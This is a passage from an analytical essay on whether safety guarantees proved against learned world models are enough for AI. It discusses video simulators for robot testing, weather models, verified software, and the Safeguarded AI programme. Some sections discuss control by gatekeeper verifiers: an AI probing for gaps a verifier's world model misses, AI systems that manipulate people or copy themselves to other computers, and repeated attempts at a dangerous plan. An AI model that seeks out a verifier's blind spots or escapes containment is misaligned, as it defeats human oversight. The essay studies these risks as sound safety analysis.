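Even a true bound on latent error might not be enough, because the latent state can omit something that matters. Two bags may look the same to both cameras although one has its sweets near the opening. If earlier images don't reveal the difference either, the encoder gives both bags the same latent state, but the same lift spills only one of them. No predictor that returns a single next state can be right about both. Engineers using a neural ODE choose state variables that they believe determine the future, whereas a proof that uses a learned latent state needs the additional premise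 that this state does so.

Using the learned specification also requires assuming that ℓ is negative in every state people would call unsafe. This assumption can fail if sweets fall behind the bag, where no camera can see them, because people label the image safe and the network learns that label. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user define the hazard with an image while the robot is running. This avoids training a new filter for each hazard, but a single image doesn't determine which other scenes count as the same hazard.

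### Testing robot policies in a video model

Some world models generate video of what a robot's cameras would show. The robot's policy chooses an action based on the generated images, the model generates the next images, and the cycle repeats. A person or another AI model then watches the video and decides whether the robot completed the task. This is testing in a learned simulator, so it proves nothing about the real robot or even about the model.

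Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to produce four camera views at once. The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in eight-second rollouts. The video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. The team also tested the best version with changed backgrounds, toys added as distractions, or unfamiliar objects. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86.

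The team also used the model to look for hazards. In one generated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. This is a good use of an imperfect model, because a real test can confirm each hazard found this way. A search that finds no hazard is much weaker evidence, since the model has trouble with small objects and sometimes makes new ones appear.

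Later studies report closer agreement with real tests over longer rollouts. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds for eight policies, and the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real tests. The model bases each new frame on at most the last 77, about five seconds of video, so it could lose track of an object that has been hidden for longer. The AI judge gave partial credit for progress made before the video went wrong. When it scored only success or failure, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.970 to 0.922, so some of the agreement came from the partial credit.

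Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to place the robots in spacecraft, mines and nuclear facilities, and the correlation with the same leaderboard was still 0.970. But that leaderboard came from tests in ordinary surroundings, because nobody had tested the robots in the new ones. So the model's ranking hardly changed, but we don't know whether the real ranking would have.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies in 90 sessions each. That test was easier in one respect, because the model received each policy's action sequence in advance, so an error in the video could not change the policy's actions.

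Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still contain large errors. If four policies actually succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time and a model predicts 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is half the true rate. The direction of the error also varies between models. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, whereas *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two other models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. A consistent bias does little harm when choosing the best policy, but a safety claim requires the actual failure rate.

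*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether policies fail in the same way inside seven world models as outside them, mostly using conventional simulators for comparison. On one set of 20 tasks, the models' estimates of how often policies made planning or movement errors were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked overall success was poor at showing the stage at which each policy tended to fail.

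Zhang and colleagues' most worrying result for safety concerns small changes to a scene. They looked for pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped, for example because a basket had moved. The world models underestimated the drop in 95.2 per cent of cases. A policy might therefore look reliable in the model even when the basket has moved far enough for the policy to fail in the reference simulator. A main purpose of a safety test is to find the distance at which the policy stops working.

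*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Rankings can also depend on technical settings. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two policies when the models used only two processing steps per prediction.

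### Drift in long rollouts

Errors accumulate over a rollout in large models as they do in small ones. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

Better training can keep a world model's forecasts accurate for longer. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how long the error in forecasts of a chaotic system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, stayed below a fixed limit. The error stayed below the limit for 3.87 units of time with a standard latent model and 6.97 with a model of the same size trained differently.

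*DRILL* (2026) shows how drift affects policies trained inside a world model. With an existing method, the policy's score fell from 67.4 to 49.8 as the rollouts grew from 20 to 200 steps. With the best new method, the score rose from 74.4 at 20 steps to 83.4 at 100, then fell to 78.6 at 200. Longer rollouts gave the policy more to learn from until the errors outweighed the benefit.

Drift is hard to measure because most video rollouts have no recording of what should have happened. *WorldCycle* (Gu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reversing the actions. If a camera moves forward and then back by the same amount, the last image should match the first. Leading models failed this test, and training on it reduced the drift by up to 44 per cent. A model that ignored every command and showed a still picture would pass, so the training also rewards following commands.

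One-step accuracy is a poor guide to performance over many steps. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a latent model on a navigation task. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The least accurate version was by far the best at planning over the longer horizon, and the other two did worse than random actions. This is consistent with Grönwall's bound, which is only an upper limit, but it means that reducing the average one-step error may not produce a better planner.

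*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that most benchmarks give results at a single horizon, so they don't show how quickly a model's predictions get worse as the horizon grows. *From Generation to Simulation* (August 2026) still listed as an open question whether anyone can bound the growth of rollout error for a given model design and range of actions.

### Weather forecasts

Weather is a favourable case for learned models. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, describes the atmosphere with 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at each of about a million grid points, or about 235 million numbers in total. It predicts the next state from two states six hours apart, and repeats this step to forecast up to ten days ahead. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, which solves physical equations, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

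GraphCast learned from about 57,000 weather states, spaced six hours apart over 39 years. Samples could never cover a space with 235 million dimensions, but accurate forecasts don't require that because the same physics applies everywhere and the air at one place depends mostly on the air around it a few hours earlier. The network can use the same learned rules across the globe, so each state provides about a million local examples, while a neural ODE fitted to one small machine gets no such extra data.

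Weather services can also compare each forecast with what happened a few days later, and they have done so through thousands of different weather patterns. Forecasts do not affect the weather, so past accuracy is good evidence of future accuracy under similar conditions. The same record would be weaker evidence for a model that a planner uses to choose its actions, because the model's predictions would then influence which situations arise.

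Even for GraphCast, a learned weather model, there is no proven bound on how far its predictions can differ from the real atmosphere. Researchers have measured its average errors but have not proved anything about the atmosphere or about the model's own rollouts. Chaos limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks, however good the model is.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on rare extremes. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all hurricanes of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of another weather network, FourCastNet. Its accuracy on ordinary weather hardly changed, but it underestimated category 5 storms, which were stronger than any it had trained on. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast some strong storms in that basin, because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

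## Whether guarantees relative to a model are enough for AI safety

Nobody has proved how far a large learned model can be wrong about the real world, so a safety guarantee proved against such a model would rest partly on unproved premises. The guarantee could still be worth having, but its value depends on how people use it, because a false premise does the most damage when there is no other safeguard.

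### Gatekeepers, components and evidence

Gatekeeping is the most demanding job for a guarantee relative to a model. An untrusted AI system proposes an action, which goes ahead only if a verifier confirms a proof that the action is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this arrangement, writing that the verifier must approve any output. If the world model leaves out a way of causing harm, the gatekeeper will not block an action for causing harm in that way.

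A guarantee can also cover a single component, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a chip that works only in one country. This kind of guarantee does not extend to the whole AI system, and its world model can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues think such components may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not.

Developers can also treat a guarantee as evidence and weigh it alongside tests, monitoring and experience with similar systems. Hatfield-Dodds takes this view in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calling verification an important part of a portfolio.

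| Proposal | Job of the guarantee | What the world model must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems | Gatekeeper, built from verified components | The hardware, attacks on it, and the actions an AI system may request |
| Bengio's "cautious scientist" | Gatekeeper that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high | Every way an action could cause harm |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 plan | Gatekeeper for powerful AI | The setting in which the AI system works, such as a power grid |
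| Safeguarded AI, 2026 plan | Components, starting with software | A program's inputs and an attacker's abilities |
| Hatfield-Dodds's portfolio | Evidence | Whatever the particular proof is about |

Some advocates want more than one of these. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for gatekeepers but also recommend "defence in depth", or several layers of protection. Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to contain AI systems that might manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers but could not discover new physics by thought alone. A commenter called the approach one slice of Swiss cheese, a barrier with holes that other barriers have to cover, and added that "guaranteed" would then be the wrong word. Ammann replied that this was not Ammann's view of the approach.

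A gatekeeper also depends on facts outside its world model. A thief who copies the AI system can run it without the gatekeeper, and a competitor may never install one. Someone has to show that the proof applies to the machine in use, not a slightly different one. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and accepts that the hardware must be trustworthy too. Another commenter asks how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI systems only for tasks where they can prove that a solution is correct and unique.

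### The objection, from radar to AI

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the program correct would not have prevented the alarm. The program worked as its designers intended, but their model of the sky did not include radar echoes from the moon.

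Smith distinguishes a program's relationship to a model from the model's relationship to the world. A proof of correctness covers only the first. It shows that the program agrees with a specification, and both use the model's terms, so Smith would rather call the result "relative consistency". The specification can also fail to express what people want. For example, if it asks for a program that takes a number C and finds A and B with A × B = C, a program that always answers 1 and C provably meets it.

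*Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) makes the objection on philosophical grounds. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process. Fetzer concluded that a general and completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten researchers called the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They said it attacked a claim nobody in the field had made, since many technical papers carefully stated the limits of their proofs. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two pioneers of the field, had made the claim in their work.

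The two sides disagreed more about whether anyone had overclaimed than about logic. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The blogger egdaylight, who quotes this line, points out that Leveson was repeating Smith's concern.

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes a similar argument that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. This is because natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect them, and because different models can produce the same results. For example, a groundwater model with heavy rain and very permeable rock can predict the same well levels as one with light rain and less permeable rock, but pollution would travel much faster in the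 first. Correct predictions of well levels therefore do not show which model is right about pollution.

Others in the field disagreed. Rykiel (1996) notes that some authors think models can be validated while others think they can only be invalidated, and that some use "validation" to mean a statistical comparison with data. A model can pass such a comparison, and be good enough for a particular use, without being true in every respect. So Oreskes and colleagues' argument rules out certainty but not justified confidence.

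In 2024, Andrew Dickson applied the objection to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Ammann quotes his example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, in which engineers proved that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely. Ammann agrees that guarantees are about a model, but replies that a loose model can still include what actually happens, that a monitor can detect mismatches, and that the approach never offered complete safety.

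The objection is correct, but it applies equally to bridge design calculations, which also rely on simplified models. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. However, bridge engineers also add safety margins, test their materials, inspect finished bridges and learn from collapses, so their record is evidence for using models together with other safeguards.

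### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how doubt about an argument changes the risk it supports, in a paper called *Probing the Improbable*. For a safety proof, their reasoning gives

P(harm) = P(harm if the premises are true) × P(premises are true) + P(harm if the premises are false) × P(premises are false)

Suppose a proof limits the risk of a disaster to one in a million if its premises are true, and we are 90 per cent confident that they are. This case contributes at most 0.0000009 to the total risk. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the premises are false, and the proof does not limit the risk in that case. The total risk could therefore be as high as about 10 per cent.

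| Proved risk | Confidence in the premises | Highest possible total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 90% | about 10% |
| 1 in a billion | 90% | about 10% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | about 1% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | about 0.01% |

Better support for the premises would help much more here than a proof a thousand times stronger, which would make almost no difference. In the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, for example, the designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. More precise arithmetic based on the same assumption would not have corrected their estimate.

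The highest total assumes that a false premise always leads to disaster, which is often too pessimistic. On a dry floor, the wheeled robot that Wang and colleagues tested sometimes left its computed sets without hitting anything. If a false premise leads to disaster only once in 100 cases, the total risk in our example is about 0.1 per cent. That is still a thousand times the proved figure, and the 1-in-100 rate has to come from evidence outside the proof. That rate could be much higher for an AI system that searches for actions its verifier will accept, because the search may find the places where the world model is wrong.

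A second safeguard reduces the risk if it does not share the first one's mistakes. If the risk of disaster from false premises is at most 10 per cent, a monitor that prevents nine out of ten of those disasters lowers the maximum to 1 per cent. A simulation based on the same world model provides no such protection. Smith makes this point about simulated wars, which test a program against its designers' model rather than the world.

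Dalrymple and colleagues would reduce a guarantee by the chance that the world model is wrong, but that chance is hard to estimate. If many people have verified and then attacked a type of software, we can count how often the premises of the proofs failed. Nobody has such a record for world models of societies, so a figure like 90 per cent would be a judgement.

### Whether every safety strategy needs a world model

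Dalrymple and colleagues defend the approach as Ammann does, by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it any other way.

They are right that every strategy has assumptions. Their example of a test is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without human intervention, from which they infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. If the true rate were exactly one per million miles, the car would have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure, so the test supports their conclusion with only 63 per cent confidence. Three million miles without a failure would support it with 95 per cent confidence. In both cases, one has to assume that future roads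 and drivers resemble those in the test.

The claim about explicitness is only partly true. A readable world model shows the assumptions its designers put in, so a regulator or a rival can challenge each one. Smith, who criticizes the word "correctness", agrees that trying to write a proof exposes vague assumptions and often uncovers bugs. But the model will omit anything its designers never thought of, such as the moon over Greenland. Smith gives the example of a contract for a refrigerator, in which a careful buyer would specify the temperature, volume and power consumption, but would probably not think to add that the refrigerator must not throw things across the room when someone opens the door. If the world model is a large neural network, even the assumptions it contains are hard to find.

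The final step, from "no adequate world model" to "no way to ensure safety", depends on what counts as a world model. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. A randomised trial can measure how often a drug causes a side effect without any model of the body, provided future patients resemble those in the trial. If we count that assumption as a world model, the claim that safety requires one becomes true, but it no longer favours proofs about detailed models over trials.

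Defenders of guarantees can answer that a trial does not *ensure* anything, especially about rare disasters. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without one, and nobody would want to run that experiment. This is a strong reason to want more than tests. However, if a false premise would be disastrous, a proof has a similar problem. Keeping the total risk to one in a million requires at least 99.9999 per cent confidence in the premises, and it is hard to imagine what could justify that much confidence in most premises about people or economies.

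Ammann claims more modestly that guaranteed safe AI does not obviously need more assumptions, or more doubtful ones, than other approaches. Whether it does probably depends on the task. A proof about a program that filters internet traffic needs assumptions about the hardware and the program's inputs, and it covers inputs that no tester would try. A proof about a chatbot would need assumptions about every reader.

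### What a capable AI system would show about world models

The other defence is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

A dangerous system can succeed without being reliable, though. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the system makes 50 independent attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To prevent this, the verifier has to be right about all 50. The system can also choose plans that are easy to predict and ignore everything that does not affect them, but the world model has to cover any plan the system might propose.

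An AI system also doesn't need accurate long-range predictions to act reliably. Knuth and colleagues showed this with robots that corrected their course at every step. For example, let x be a system's distance from its target. At each step the real system multiplies x by 1.5, then adds the control u and a disturbance of at most 0.1. The AI system's model uses 1.2 instead of 1.5. If x starts at 1 and there is no control or disturbance, the model predicts 6.2 after ten steps, but the true value is 57.7, so the model is useless for predicting that far ahead. But if the AI system measures x at every step and applies u = −1.2x, the next value is 0.3x plus the disturbance, so x soon settles within about 0.14 of the target and stays there.

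A proof can exploit feedback too. Suppose the verifier knows only that the multiplier is between 1 and 1.6. With the same control, the size of the next value is at most

0.4 × |x| + 0.1

If x is within 1/6 of the target now, it will be at most 0.4/6 + 0.1 = 1/6 away at the next step, and the same holds at every later step. This proves that the system stays near its target forever, for every multiplier in the range, without predicting where it will be at any particular time. The example supports a weaker form of the defence, in which a crude model may be enough for a proof where it is enough, with feedback, for reliable control.

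The proof requires information that the AI system can do without. The assumed limits on the multiplier have to be true, and this argument would fail if the multiplier could be as high as 2.2. The AI system can try a control and see what happens, but the verifier has to know the range in advance. The verifier also has to know the control rule. Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of large models intractable to reason about, and Ammann largely agrees, which is why these proposals check what an AI system produces and not its internal workings. The AI system could design a simple rule such as u = −1.2x and submit it for verification. This plan is promising for a voltage controller, but it does not help with a system that has to decide for itself what to write in each email.

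Feedback also works only for harm that someone can measure and reverse, such as a wrong temperature in a building. It would not help with a dangerous DNA sequence that a laboratory has already shipped.

Finally, an accurate world model inside a powerful AI system would show that the world is predictable enough for some purposes, but it might be of little use to a verifier. It could be spread over billions of weights that nobody can read or audit, and people who relied on it would have to trust the system they are trying to check.

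### Where proofs about software have held

Software verification has the longest record of proofs about systems that real attackers target. One of its best-known successes is the microkernel seL4, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as the specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written machine-level code and the hardware worked correctly. Researchers later removed the compiler assumption for some processors by checking the compiled machine code directly.

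DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested verified software in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. Its engineers put seL4 and other verified components into a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter, then invited professional hackers to attack the aircraft. In one exercise, the hackers started with control of the helicopter's camera software. They could crash it but could not reach the flight controls from there. According to Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, the components withstood sustained attack, including on a helicopter with people on board.

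These proofs were about components. They showed that one program could not interfere with another, but they did not show that the helicopter would stay in the air. Their world model consisted of a processor and whatever inputs an attacker might send, so it did not need to include aerodynamics or a theory of how attackers think.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, offer a direct comparison between verified and ordinary software. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to many C compilers and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its translation preserves what a program does. They found no errors in its verified core after about six years of processor time spent testing, although the other compilers had errors in the equivalent part. The bugs they found in CompCert were in code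 the proof didn't cover or in the assumptions it relied on. For example, CompCert's model of one processor allowed numbers of any size in an instruction where the real chip had room for only 16 bits.

### Where the assumptions failed

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such weak points in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent even when messages get lost. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. One system's proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the system used a network service that sometimes does.

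All three systems had bugs in something their proofs assumed to be correct. The researchers chose a small sample of systems from research groups rather than mature products, but the result still suggests that 90 per cent confidence in every premise of a newly verified system would be too high, even when people built the whole environment. Encouragingly, the bugs were concentrated in a small part of the code. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test that part, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

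Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published a more famous failure the same year, an attack on Wi-Fi called KRACK. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved years earlier that this exchange keeps the key secret. The attack works as follows:

- The phone receives the third message, installs the key and sends the fourth message.
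- The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the router sends the third one again.
- The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter that it uses to encrypt each packet of data.
- The phone now encrypts new packets with the same combinations of key and counter as old ones, which can allow the attacker to decrypt them.

The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem remained true. But its model did not describe when a phone installs the key, and users care about keeping their data secret, not just the key. Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a proof for the corrected protocol, using a model that included key installation and the counters.

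These cases suggest that proofs succeed to the extent that engineers can make the environment fit the model. A processor follows its instruction set because its makers designed it to, and a kernel can reject any input its specification does not allow. If a proof assumes that messages never arrive twice, a programmer can add code that discards duplicates. Engineers cannot make the weather or human readers fit a world model in this way.

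Control over the environment is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a reliable model. People designed every part of Wi-Fi and the model still left out the step that mattered, while astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without any control over the solar system. A model seems to be reliable when few things can influence the outcome and the modellers know what they are. Engineers can often arrange this in software, but even there attackers have repeatedly found influences that the model lacked. For example, rapidly accessing one row of a memory chip over and over can change the data in the next row, which no ordinary model of a program allows for.

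Software engineers also get many chances to learn. After KRACK, they patched the devices and extended the model. A gatekeeper for an AI system that could cause irreversible harm might have to be right before anyone has discovered a step missing from its model.

### AI systems that write the proofs

Proofs about software have traditionally taken much expert labour. According to Ammann's thesis, the effort has scaled poorly with system size, and AI tools could change that. Ammann reports in an essay that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26 to 63 per cent within a year, and by November 2026 Qian and Platzer could use an AI model to help write their verified checkers. But Ammann also warns in the thesis that AI systems can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that verification has not kept pace.

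Many AI-written proofs may be narrow. A proof might show, for instance, that a library never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is much weaker than the seL4 proof, which covers everything the kernel does. Even so, narrow proofs for many libraries could remove a large number of the flaws that attackers use.

A proof checker is also harder to fool than a set of tests. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple points out that a program with a proof has to be right in all cases, not only the tested ones. But it only has to meet the specification, so an AI system rewarded for any proved program could answer Smith's factoring task with 1 and C every time. As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in specifications and assumptions make up a larger share of the remaining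 risk. Ammann's thesis predicts this, and the programme is paying for tools that help people check specifications by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with learned models of physical or social systems. The hard part is establishing the premise that the model is close enough to reality, and an AI system can't derive that from the model, however good it is at mathematics. It could still help by, for example, proposing experiments or looking for causes that a model has left out.

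### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course

The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI systems could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and so help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. One part of the programme would develop mathematical tools, another would train specialised AI systems to use them, and a third would apply both.

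Shortly before second-phase applications closed, the agency, ARIA, stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised systems. In the interview, published on November 28, 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme director, said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought general-purpose models would soon be able to do most of what the specialised ones were for, so ARIA would probably end up choosing no team. They stopped after a colleague asked why they did not do so immediately.

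The agency moved the £18 million meant for that work to the mathematical tools, and broadened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and systems with many AI agents. Ammann's thesis, which replaced the original plan in May 2026, gives another reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient. Agreement matters because a gatekeeper around one company's AI system gives little protection from another company's system that has none.

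Neither reason is a finding that world models don't work. According to the interview, ARIA's conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged", and the thesis still includes plans to model physical systems. But because of the change, the programme has not tested its original claim about gatekeepers for powerful AI, so it provides no evidence for that claim either.

The programme is starting with cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall for the connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control centres. These connections once used dedicated wires but now often run over the internet. According to the interview, researchers get results faster in information technology, and AI progress will let more people launch sophisticated attacks. ARIA also had a direct link to HACMS, the earlier success with helicopters, because Kathleen Fisher,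 who had led it, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

Cybersecurity needs a far smaller world model than many of the uses Dalrymple and colleagues first described. In their example of translating a program from one language to another, the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. In their example of an AI system that designs ways to stabilise the climate, it is a model of how the climate responds to each intervention. A verified firewall would be good evidence that AI can help people build secure components, but it would be little help in judging whether anyone can establish the premises of a guarantee about the climate.

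The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its thesis describes the hope of expanding to energy, transport and supply chains as the tools improve. The thesis also lists climate, epidemics and the wider economy as subjects for scientific models, but suggests that verification in these fields may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct, because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain.
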